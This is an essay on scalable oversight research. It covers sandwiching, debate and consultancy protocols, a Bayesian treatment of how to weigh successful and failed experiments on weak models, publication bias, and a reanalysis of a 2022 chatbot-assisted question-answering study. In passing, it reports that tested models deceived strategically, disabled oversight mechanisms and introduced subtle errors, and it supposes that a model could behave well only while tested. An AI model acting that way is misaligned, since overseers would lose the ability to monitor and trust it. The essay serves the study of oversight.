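# Are Failed and Successful Scalable Oversight Experiments on Today's Models Weighed Evenly?

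## Oversight experiments and the argument that models are too weak

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems at tasks where the supervisor is less capable than the system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe these as systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Anthropic, the AI company behind that paper, still uses the term in roughly this sense in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which applies it to the alignment of models smarter than people.

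The problem comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the first model learns to produce answers that score well. This depends on people recognising good answers. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if people cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who doesn't understand the science has no good way to reward a better report over a worse one.

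Some tasks, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, avoid this difficulty because a computer can check the result. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that creative writing and experimental design are harder to check this way.

Researchers have proposed several protocols for such cases. Each protocol sets fixed rules for who argues what and who decides. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using one in production. Almost everything known about these protocols therefore comes from theory and experiments.

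### Sandwiching

Oversight methods are meant for questions that no person can answer, so experimenters cannot check the answers to those questions either. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, explain that this problem is unavoidable. If an independent source of truth existed, developers would train on it directly, and without one they cannot measure whether the method found the right answer. Irving and Askell suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not.

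Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned this idea into a general design in 2021 and called it sandwiching. The model knows more about some task than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question, prompt or train it, but they may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts check the work.

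Cotra gives the example, retold by Bowman and colleagues, of getting medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of dated or debunked research and amateur writing from social media. People with no medical training would try to get it to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or a medical text. They might ask each question in many different ways and accept only answers it gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. Clinicians would then judge the advice.

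One round of this experiment tests one version of a method. Bowman and colleagues describe a longer programme in which researchers revise the method after each expert verdict and try again, until non-experts can get the task right the first time with no expert to correct them. A method that reached that point across many tasks would be a candidate for use on systems that exceed every expert. Using it on those systems would still be an extrapolation, because the experiment only covers tasks that somebody can mark.

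Full sandwiching is expensive, so most experiments simplify it. Experimenters can replace the experts with an answer key, or create an information asymmetry by hiding from the judge a text that the other participants can read. They can also use a capability gap, where a weaker model, or a person without the relevant expertise, judges a stronger model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose the capability gap in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They argue that it captures more of what makes a system hard to oversee, including its persuasiveness, than an information asymmetry does.

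### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Researchers have tested debate more than any other oversight protocol. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training rewards each system for winning, and one side's win is the other's loss.

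Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point the debaters still contest, without knowing everything that bears on the choice. The scheme depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues present as a hypothesis to test: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

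They also had a mathematical reason to think that a weak judge might be enough. Suppose the judge is an algorithm limited to polynomial time, which means roughly that its workload grows at a manageable rate as questions get longer. Working alone, it can settle the problems in the class P. If an AI system gives it a candidate solution to check, it can settle those in NP. If two opposing systems argue before it for a polynomial number of turns, it can settle those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains P and NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger than either.

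Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy. Their proof assumes optimal play, meaning both debaters always make their best move, so it does not cover real models, which sometimes make worse moves, especially when they are weak.

Debate experiments also need a baseline, and Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to provide one. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. The researchers meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person who cannot check the answer deals with a single system that may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure in everyday use, whenever someone decides whether to accept one model's answer.

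The forced assignment makes consultancy easy to beat, because an adviser that must defend the wrong answer half the time will mislead people more often than one that usually knows the right answer and is free to give it. In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) therefore proposed a version in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend and is rewarded in training for being convincing.

An adviser that wants only to convince the judge, and knows how convincing the best case for each answer would be, will pick the correct answer exactly when the best case for it is more convincing than the best case for the incorrect one. So even a scheming model has to give the correct answer wherever that answer is easier to argue.

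Someone replying to Roger's post doubted that this condition holds when the judge hears only one side. A non-expert could accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and just as easily accept one that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge hears both arguments and has to choose between them.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) later tested open consultancy alongside the ordinary kind. They also added an open form of debate, in which one debater picks its answer and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy as their main baseline because it lacks a critic but doesn't force anyone to argue for a false answer.

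A result is positive if a protocol improved oversight over a stated baseline, and negative if it failed to improve oversight or made it worse. The same accuracy under debate could therefore be a positive result when the baseline is consultancy and a negative one when it is open consultancy.

### The weak-model caveat

Sandwiching lets researchers experiment on current models, but they worry more about future ones. Near the start of their paper, Bowman and colleagues write that current systems differ in many important ways from the future systems they most want to be able to align, so that oversight techniques are "often both unnecessary and cumbersome". Someone who can spot the mistake in an answer by reading it doesn't need a debate about it, and holding one takes longer. On this view, a protocol could show little benefit now and still be worth having later. The argument that present models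 are too weak for an oversight result to be decisive is the weak-model caveat.

The argument that models are too weak predates 2022. In 2018 Irving and colleagues described unrestricted dialogue models as far from human performance, and they ran their first experiment on images instead. In 2019 Irving and Askell called machine learning "too primitive" for many interesting tasks and proposed using people as the debaters until models were capable enough. In 2021 Cotra acknowledged that models might not yet be strong enough to hold debates or give evaluators meaningful help. These statements all preceded the language-model experiments now in dispute, so nobody could have made them to excuse a particular failure.

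In 2023 Michael and colleagues wrote that if debate does not improve the oversight of current models, the reason may be that those models have not reached human level at deception, as consultants, or at argumentation, as debaters. They also allowed that their prompts might have failed to draw out abilities the model did have. In the later talk, Michael recommended debate for hard tasks "once the models are strong enough for this to matter".

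Kenton and colleagues prompted already trained models to act as debaters and consultants, but they acknowledge that they care most about how models behave after the game's incentives have shaped them through training. This limitation would apply to a very strong model too, and it is as much a reason to doubt successful experiments as failed ones.

The caveat that models are too weak also goes out of date. An argument about GPT-3 does not automatically apply to Claude Opus 4.5, which Carro and colleagues used as a debater. Anyone who applies the caveat to a new experiment needs to say which model was too weak and for what task.

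### What weakness does in each role

A model can serve as a helper that gives the judge facts, arguments or criticism, as the debater with the correct answer does. A weak helper makes failure more likely. Irving and Askell note that debaters who are bad at predicting which debates they will win cannot think of the important arguments, and answer quality drops. The judge may then reach the wrong answer even though the protocol's rules were sound.

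A model can also serve as an adversary that tries to mislead the judge. Bowman and colleagues see an advantage in debate because it pushes even a normally helpful model to make the best case for a wrong answer, which gives the human participants a harder and more realistic test. But if the model lies badly, the experiment succeeds too easily. Irving and Askell warned about experiments in which honesty seems to win only because the liars lack practice. They had the same worry about human debaters, because an expert in some science may never have had to construct a consistent false story, and a liar who takes longer to answer reveals the lie.

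The remaining role is the judge, and a weak one can make a protocol look worse or better than it is. Irving and Askell suspected, on what they called "only intuition", that debate corrects the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the errors of judges below it. A judge who cannot follow a good rebuttal will make a sound protocol look useless. A protocol can also look too good because a weak judge scores poorly without help, so almost any information raises the score, even a single quotation that settles the question before the judge has weighed an argument.

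Making the judge stronger only partly solves the problem, because when the judge knows nearly as much as the debaters, the protocol has little knowledge gap to close.

When two copies of one model debate each other, any weakness affects both the honest side and the lying side, and it is hard to predict which effect will be larger. In consultancy, models that lie badly fool fewer judges, so consultancy scores well and debate has less room to improve on it. Poor lying can therefore make debate more accurate while shrinking its advantage over consultancy. This is presumably why Michael and colleagues listed deception among the missing abilities.

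### The charge and the defence

Critics, mostly in replies on discussion forums, charge that proponents of scalable oversight count successful experiments on present models as support for a method but call failed ones premature because the models are too weak. If so, no result on present models could count against a method, and the successes would be weaker evidence than they seem.

In the replies to the Alignment Forum post on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, one reader praised the equal emphasis on positive and negative results. Another feared that research on debate would produce an approach that appears to work but later fails catastrophically before it produced one that does work. This reader worried that overconfidence in the method could lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. A third participant answered that safety work in other fields mostly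 ignored this effect and still reduced risk, and gave seat belts as a likely example. Neither of the first two accused the researchers of weighing their results unevenly.

The defence is that a first success under poor conditions may be more informative than a first failure. If weak helpers make failure likely whether or not a method is sound, a success is more surprising than a failure.

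## When unequal weight on successes and failures is justified

Whether this defence works depends on how much more likely a success is if the method is sound than if it is unsound. If weak models give sound and unsound methods the same one-in-ten chance of success, a success is surprising but gives no reason to think the method is sound.

### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the odds after seeing a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

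The encyclopedia's example is an American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000. About 0.9% of that population died during the year. People aged 75 or over made up 57% of those who died but only about 5.6% of those who survived. Learning that the person was 75 or over therefore multiplies the odds of death by about ten, raising the probability from about 0.9% to 8.2%. Death is still unlikely despite this strong evidence because its initial probability was so low.

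Doctors judge diagnostic tests in the same way. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Doctors can estimate both by trying the test on patients whose condition they know. Oversight researchers can't do this, because nobody yet knows whether any protocol works on systems beyond expert level. They have to estimate the likelihoods by judgement, and much of the disagreement about weak models is about those estimates.

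### Two illustrative tests

Let H be the hypothesis that a protocol will work on systems beyond expert level, and suppose someone initially gives it a 50% probability. All probabilities below are illustrative.

Test A has weak debaters and is hard to pass, even for a sound protocol. The probability of success is 0.3 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false.

Test B has a weak adversary, so even an unsound protocol can pass it easily. The probability of success is 0.95 if H is true and 0.8 if H is false.

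| | Test A (weak debaters) | Test B (weak adversary) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success if H is true | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Probability of success if H is false | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| A success multiplies the odds by | 3 | 1.19 |
| A failure multiplies the odds by | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Probability of H after a success | 75% | 54% |
| Probability of H after a failure | 44% | 20% |

In medical terms, Test A has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 90%, while Test B has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 20%. A doctor would take a positive result on Test A seriously and give little weight to a negative one, and would do the opposite with Test B.

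So it can be reasonable to give successes more weight than failures, or the reverse. Because the models are weak in both tests, their weakness doesn't settle which weighting is right. A debate between two copies of one weak model is partly Test A and partly Test B.

The differences grow as results accumulate. In Test A, one success and four failures leave H at 52%, and a fifth failure lowers it to 46%. In Test B, about eight successes offset one failure.

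Five failures in Test A with no successes lower the probability of H to about 22%. This assumes the tests are independent: once we know whether H is true, one test's result doesn't help us predict another's. Failures that share one generation of models are not independent. In the extreme case, all five tests must come out the same way because they use the same model, so the last four failures add no evidence and the probability stays at 44%, where it was after the first. Real experiments fall somewhere between 22% and 44%.

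Successes need the same correction. Five independent successes in Test B would raise H to about 70%, but H might stay close to 54% if all five protocols were tested against the same poor liar.

### Why failures must count for something

If success is evidence for H, then success is more probable when H is true than when it is false. A null result counts as a failure here, so every test ends in either success or failure, and the probabilities of the two add up to 1 whether or not H is true. Failure is therefore less probable when H is true than when it is false, which makes it evidence against H. So it is incoherent to count successes but not failures, though it can be coherent to give failures less weight, as Test A shows.

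Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) derives a more general rule. Before a test, the average of the beliefs one might hold after it, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the belief one holds now:

P(H) = P(success) × P(H | success) + P(failure) × P(H | failure)

P(H | success) is the probability of H after a success. In Test A, someone who starts with a 50% probability for H should expect a success 20% of the time. A success would raise that probability by 25 percentage points, and a failure would lower it by 6.25. Failure is four times as likely as success, so it has to change the probability by a quarter as much.

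Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. In these trials, a bad life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good life, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. Both fear in prison and a lack of fear also counted as proof. Anyone following a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments, but Spee ministered to enough of the condemned to hear them all.

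The same problem arises when people read oversight experiments one at a time. A paper may be right to attribute its failure to weak models. The problem is visible only when someone compares that paper with ones that succeeded on similar models and checks whether their readers made a similar allowance. Yudkowsky notes that scientists write down their predictions in advance for this reason. A researcher who says before a debate experiment that the model is probably too weak has committed to treating a success as surprising, and is much more justified in discounting a failure.

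If present models are so weak that an experiment would fail whether or not the protocol is sound, its failure carries no information about the protocol. But a single success on such a model would show that failure was not certain.

Giving failures a tiny weight instead of none avoids the contradiction, but it has a price. Suppose someone says that a success multiplies the odds by 3 and a failure multiplies them by 0.95. Let b be the probability of success if H is false. The probability of success if H is true must then be 3b, and the weight on failures requires that

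1 − 3b = 0.95 × (1 − b)

This gives b = 0.05 ÷ 2.05, or about 0.024, and 3b is about 0.073, so such a test succeeds about 7% of the time if H is true and about 2% of the time if it is false. Someone who starts out giving H a 50% chance should expect only about 5% of these tests to succeed.

Twenty tests of this kind should produce about one success. If the tests were independent, the probability of ten successes would be below one in a million, even if H were true. A literature with many successes therefore cannot support that weighting. If someone who gives H a 50% probability expects half the tests to succeed, and a success triples the odds of H, a failure must cut those odds to a third.

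Weights can differ between experiments. A proponent could coherently say that the successes came from easier tests than the failures did, but then either those successes count for less than a factor of 3, or a failure on one of the easier tests would have been very damaging.

### Poor elicitation and outdated models

One argument for discounting failures is that a success shows something is possible, while a failure may only show that the experimenters went about it badly. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) says that a claim that a model cannot do something "is only as good as the effort spent asking". *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests for dangerous abilities cannot set an upper limit on what a system can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out its full ability. Scores on many benchmarks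 keep rising even when the underlying model stays the same.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's abilities through prompts, tools or further training. Poor elicitation is a fair reason to discount a failed debate, but a weaker one as researchers try harder. Suppose better prompts and training raise a sound protocol's chance of passing Test A from 0.3 to 0.8 and leave an unsound protocol's chance at 0.1. A failure now lowers the probability of H to 18%, rather than 44% as before. The same calculation applies when a stronger model replaces a weak one.

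The argument is also weaker for oversight than for abilities. One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but not that H is true, because H claims that a protocol will work across many tasks and against systems that may be trying to defeat it. A single well-understood counterexample can be stronger evidence against a claim that broad than several successes are for it.

Poor elicitation can make successes misleading too, if a prompt fails to draw out a model's best lies. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* similarly argues that a misaligned autonomous system might use abilities that its human evaluators never discovered.

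Experiments can also fail for reasons that a stronger model would not fix. For example, *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people overseeing language models, lists several reasons why it may have missed the effects it tested for. Participants recruited online may not all have tried hard, they spent a median of seven minutes on each question, and they had no outside sources to check the model's claims against.

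Deliberately restricting what participants can do is a better reason for unequal weight. Bowman and colleagues let their participants talk to a model but not retrain it, which ruled out many possible oversight strategies. They argued that a success under this restriction is "nearly as strong" evidence as a success in the full sandwiching design. That seems right, since participants who succeed without retraining the model would presumably also succeed if they could retrain it. A failure under the same restriction is weaker evidence, because retraining might have led to a success. The argument only covers restrictions that make the task harder, and a success is weaker evidence when the task has been made easier.

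A year before that work, its lead author warned about failures at greater length in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021). Bowman argued that researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, often made current systems sound less capable than they were. One example involves SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that small automatic changes to its passages fooled models but not people. The best model they studied scored 81 on the original questions and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69. Later papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current systems.

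Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Anyone reviewing this literature would end up comparing the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of much older ones.

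Bowman therefore proposed a rule that authors describing a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it was significantly less capable than the best available, and whether the test was set up to trick it. The rule deliberately leaves out successes. Bowman explains in a footnote that researchers tend to repeat successes, but not failures, on each new generation of models, so an outdated failure is more likely to stay uncorrected.

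*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers in five applied fields, finds that studies of model capabilities still typically don't report how the researchers elicited those capabilities. It argues that the claims in such studies are really about one testing configuration.

All this is a good reason to label old failures, but not to ignore a failure on the best model available, and Bowman does not claim otherwise. He asks for high standards of evidence for negative claims as well as positive ones, and calls hype a real harm.

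Bowman's asymmetry also seems unlikely to carry over to oversight. On an ordinary benchmark, a newer model usually does better, so an old failure is the result most likely to be out of date. In an oversight experiment, a newer model may be better at both helping and deceiving, so an old success can go out of date just as easily. Researchers have also rerun some failed debate experiments on stronger models, a kind of retesting that Bowman thought failures rarely got. An oversight success that nobody has rerun against a stronger adversary needs the same label as an old failure.

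A failed experiment can be useful even when it provides only weak evidence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer examines sciences of the distant past, where researchers draw conclusions from not finding something even though they had little chance of finding it. Brewer argues that they do this because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. In a failed debate experiment, one such assumption is that the debaters were good enough to make the necessary arguments, which researchers can test directly by using better debaters.

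### Models that do not yet deceive well

The main argument for discounting successes is that a method may work only because the model is not yet trying to deceive anyone, or not yet able to. *Confirmation bias* gives the example of people who catch a model's errors by looking for contradictions. This can work on current models, but probably not on a competent deceiver that avoids contradicting itself. It could also fail on an honest model whose beliefs are consistent but wrong.

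Today's models may not try to deceive their overseers, so experimenters usually tell a model to argue for a false answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that its own results and those of earlier debate experiments therefore compare simulated honesty with simulated dishonesty, and are informative only if current models can simulate both reasonably well. A model that lies on request may lie quite differently from one with aims of its own. In principle, a model that expected its developers to retrain it for bad behaviour could also behave well throughout a test and differently afterwards.

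The claim that models cannot deceive has become harder to defend. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes earlier tests in which o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models deceived strategically across six scenarios. Their behaviour included disabling oversight mechanisms and introducing subtle errors into their work. These models are all older now, and nobody had trained them to deceive.

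Still, a model that can disable a monitor could be poor at persuading an attentive judge that a false answer is true while an opponent points out the flaws. The most useful evidence would be how often the adversary fools a judge when nobody rebuts it. If it rarely does, the experiment resembles Test B and its success means little.

Anyone who discounts a success by treating an experiment as Test B must also take a failure seriously, because a protocol that cannot handle a weak liar is unlikely to handle a strong one. Someone who dismisses a success because the adversary was weak, and would have dismissed a failure because the honest debater was weak, is treating the experiment as uninformative. That view can be reasonable, but they should state it before the results come in.

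### Results that nobody publishes

Readers often don't see every result, though the calculations so far have assumed they do. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, a mathematical study of how claims become accepted, cites an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 24 negative trials, they published only three as negative and another five as positive.

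The study models a community that tests one claim repeatedly and updates its belief after each published result, without accounting for unpublished ones. The community nearly always accepts true claims, but it often accepts false ones too. In one example, tests wrongly support a false claim 5% of the time and miss a true one 40% of the time. At those error rates, even with a demanding standard of proof, the community will probably accept a false claim unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. Demanding more evidence doesn't reliably help, because when too few negative results are published, each new publication on average makes the community more confident in the false claim.

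The same thing can happen with Test A. Suppose researchers publish every success but only some failures, and readers still multiply the odds by 3 for each success and by 0.78 for each failure. If H is false and fewer than about half of the failures are published, the published results will, on average, make readers more confident in H.

Readers who know that some failures go unpublished can correct for this by giving a published success less weight and a published failure more. If researchers publish every success and one failure in five, successes make up about 68% of published results when H is true and 36% when it is false. A reader who starts at 50% on H and does not know how many tests took place should then move to about 66% after a published success, rather than the 75% that would be right if every result were published. After a published failure, the reader should move to about 33%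 rather than 44%.

It could also help defend the weighting of 3 and 0.95, since a literature could contain many successes if most failures went unpublished. But ten successes at a success rate of 5% imply about 200 tests, 190 of them failures. All 200 results together would put the probability of H at about 78%. A reader who saw the ten successes and only ten of the failures would be more than 99.9% sure of H.

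Selection can also happen inside a single project. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a prompt, each with the odds of Test A, and reports only the best. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed 97% of the time when H is true and 65% of the time when it is false. The reported success should raise the probability of H to about 60%, but a reader who thinks the team tried only one prompt will raise it to 75%.

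Counting results would not solve these problems. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* shows that one failure with no successes and four failures with three successes can support opposite conclusions, even though failures outnumber successes by one in both records. With Test A's numbers and every result published, the first record leaves the probability of H at 44% and the second raises it to 91%. A reader therefore needs to know how hard each test was to pass and how many others were run.

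No one knows how many oversight results go unpublished. A protocol that makes judges much worse is interesting enough to publish, so the missing results are more likely to be null ones, where debate made no difference. If researchers announced experiments in advance, readers could notice when a result never appeared. Provided that researchers always publish their successes, an announced experiment that stays unpublished is a failure, and readers can give it the same weight as any other failure.

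## The 2022 chat-assistant experiment and its reanalysis

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues ran an influential early scalable oversight experiment that succeeded without using debate. They gave people an unreliable chatbot and asked them to answer hard multiple-choice questions with its help. People using the chatbot scored higher than people alone or the chatbot alone. Another team later went through the transcripts and found signs that the improvement had less to do with supervising the chatbot than it had seemed.

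### The design

The chatbot ran on an Anthropic language model with 52 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Anthropic had trained it with RLHF to be a helpful assistant. Nobody had instructed it to argue for false answers, so participants had to deal with its ordinary mistakes.

The questions came from two benchmarks. MMLU is a large set of exam-style questions on subjects such as law and sociology. QuALITY tests understanding of passages about 5,000 words long. The chatbot received the whole passage, but participants had only five minutes per question, usually too little time to read it.

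The company Surge AI recruited ten participants. Bowman and colleagues dropped two for scoring unusually high. They couldn't rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the pair suggested that one was very good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. That left four people on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it, so any benefit from practice would have raised the unassisted scores and made the chatbot look less useful.

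Participants could ask the chatbot anything. They could also reset the conversation, because the chatbot tended to stick to a mistake once it had made one. The experiment was a simplified form of sandwiching, with answer keys in place of experts.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unassisted | 57% | 49% |
| Four people voting, unassisted | 66% | 50% |
| Chatbot, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
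| Chatbot, best setting | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Four people voting, each with the chatbot | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

In the best setting, the chatbot produced 20 chains of reasoning for each question and based its answer on the one a reward model scored highest. Votes from more confident participants counted for more.

The gains were large for a method as simple as talking to a chatbot. Assisted participants scored about ten percentage points higher than the chatbot's best setting on both tasks, and every one of them scored above 71%.

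On MMLU, though, the chatbot had little or none of the knowledge advantage over its overseers that sandwiching needs. When asked directly, it scored the same as an average participant. In its best setting, it only matched four unassisted people voting together.

The chatbot also made people too confident on MMLU. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. On 84 of the 100 questions, the assisted group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. On QuALITY, confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to actual accuracy.

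### How the researchers weighed their success

Bowman and colleagues called the results an "encouraging sign that scalable oversight will be tractable to study with present models". This is a claim about research rather than about chatbots as an oversight method. They described chatting with the model as a trivial baseline, and gave six reasons why their results did not justify concluding that it would be good enough for more capable systems.

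The questions were multiple-choice with clear answers, and nobody used what participants learned to retrain the model. Questions like these are common on the web, so the model already had some training on the task, whereas oversight matters most on tasks unlike a model's training. The chatbot may also have contained knowledge that simply asking it did not bring out.

Participants saw the correct answer after each question. This encouraged them to try different strategies, but it also meant they never had to judge without an answer key whether a method was reliable enough to use, which is one of the hardest parts of oversight. The feedback doesn't seem to have taught them much, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

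Dropping the two high scorers was another limitation. Bowman and colleagues thought this was hard to avoid, because a sandwiching experiment needs participants who know less than the model. They acknowledged that it made it harder to observe cases where assistance fails to help. Finally, participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible and then gave confident wrong answers, which ruled out using the method where the stakes are high.

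This is a careful reading of a welcome result. But their argument that a success without retraining is "nearly as strong" evidence does not cover showing people the answers, which could only have made the task easier. The six reasons also leave out the possibility that the model's weakness helped produce the success.

### What the transcripts suggest

Participants described some inventive strategies. They asked for facts and definitions before asking the question itself, so that a wrong answer from the chatbot would not sway them early. They presented each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies. They also learned to trust the chatbot on facts but not on arithmetic or longer chains of reasoning. If these strategies produced the gain, the participants really were supervising the chatbot.

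Gabriel Recchia and colleagues tested this explanation in *Confirmation bias*. Bowman gave them the transcripts, along with those from a replication with a stronger model. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones. Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages, and lower when they had reset the conversation at least once. The difference in message counts was larger in the replication, with an average of 3.6 before correct answers and 5.8 before wrong ones.

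Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest. This strategy could score higher than either the person or the chatbot alone, without anyone having to judge whether the chatbot was right.

A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Someone who knows a share k of the answers, and guesses among four options on the rest, will score k + (1 − k)/4. For a score of 57.2%, the unassisted average, k is about 0.43. Suppose this person now takes the chatbot's answer on the other 57% of questions, and the chatbot is right on 57.2% of them, as it was overall. The score becomes

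0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

The assisted participants scored 75.4%. The calculation matches this score so closely partly by luck, because it assumes that people know exactly which questions they can answer and, generously, that the chatbot does as well on the questions people find hard as on the others. Still, participants could have made the whole gain on MMLU without successfully cross-examining the chatbot.

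The transcripts don't prove that longer conversations made participants less accurate. The analysis is exploratory, and people naturally talk longer about questions they find difficult, so longer conversations would go with more wrong answers even if every message helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the simple strategy may explain some of the gain. A better test would randomly limit some participants to a single message and see whether their accuracy fell.

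On QuALITY, the number of messages was almost identical for correct and wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues point out that participants could not have relied on their own knowledge there, because they had no time to read the whole passage. The participants may have contributed a different skill.

In one published transcript, a participant seems to have read the chatbot's answer carefully. The participant asked whether a character in a science-fiction story ever gets mugged. The chatbot said yes, but then described the character taking revenge on a space pirate. The participant didn't choose the option that mentioned a mugging, and got the question right. A person can catch this kind of mistake by noticing that the explanation doesn't match the answer, but a chatbot with better reading comprehension would make fewer such mistakes.

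People also improved the chatbot's answers by prompting it well. Bowman and colleagues observed that simple, systematic questioning seemed to make the model argue for the correct answer more often than it chose that answer on its own. They took this as a sign that the questioning could be automated. If a later model reasons step by step without being led, a person who contributes only such questioning has much less to add.

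### Why the advantage shrinks

Under the simple strategy, people improve on the chatbot only when they know the answer and the chatbot gets it wrong. Their gain over the chatbot alone is therefore the share of questions they know multiplied by the chatbot's error rate on those questions. With the MMLU figures, this is 0.43 × 0.428, or about 18 percentage points.

If the chatbot's error rate on those questions fell to 5%, the gain would be about two points. If the chatbot knew everything the person knew, there would be no gain, and the person would accept every mistake it made on the remaining questions, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant for.

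Recchia and colleagues also conclude that the advantage may not last, because future models are likely to have more complete factual knowledge. They cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments. People and AI together usually beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The second case is closer to what oversight researchers worry about.

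### Testing people who know little about the subject

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments of their own, registering their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. They used questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language.

The first experiment had 192 participants, who each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. (The extended version of the paper mentions GPT-4 when introducing the experiment, but its methods section and the published conference version give GPT-3.5.) The researchers chose each participant's questions so that the model, asked directly, got three of the four right. They also passed on the strategies that Bowman's participants had found useful.

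They predicted that people with the model would beat the model alone, as in 2022. Instead, the participants scored 71%, significantly below the model's 75%. Before talking to the model they had scored 55%, barely better than guessing between two options, which suggests that they knew about 10% of the answers. The calculation used for MMLU would then predict a score of about 78%, even if they deferred to the model on every other question. So people who know few of the answers themselves would be expected to gain little over the model alone.

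The participants scored lower than the model alone because they doubted it too often when it was right. They answered correctly on 72 of the 192 occasions when the model's original answer was wrong, but the overall score implies that they answered incorrectly on roughly 100 of the 576 occasions when it was right.

In 40 of those 72 corrections, the participant did scrutinize the model's claims, by drawing out contradictions, piecing the answer together from different kinds of questions, or both. In another 20, the model simply argued for the right answer, although it had chosen the wrong one when the researchers first asked. The rest included accidental answers and conversations that produced nothing useful.

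Half the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests showed no significant overall benefit. In an unplanned analysis, the participants who read the arguments were more accurate on questions the model had got wrong. A method that helps people catch errors could matter even if it barely changes their overall score, so this finding deserves a planned test.

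The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received six research questions, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

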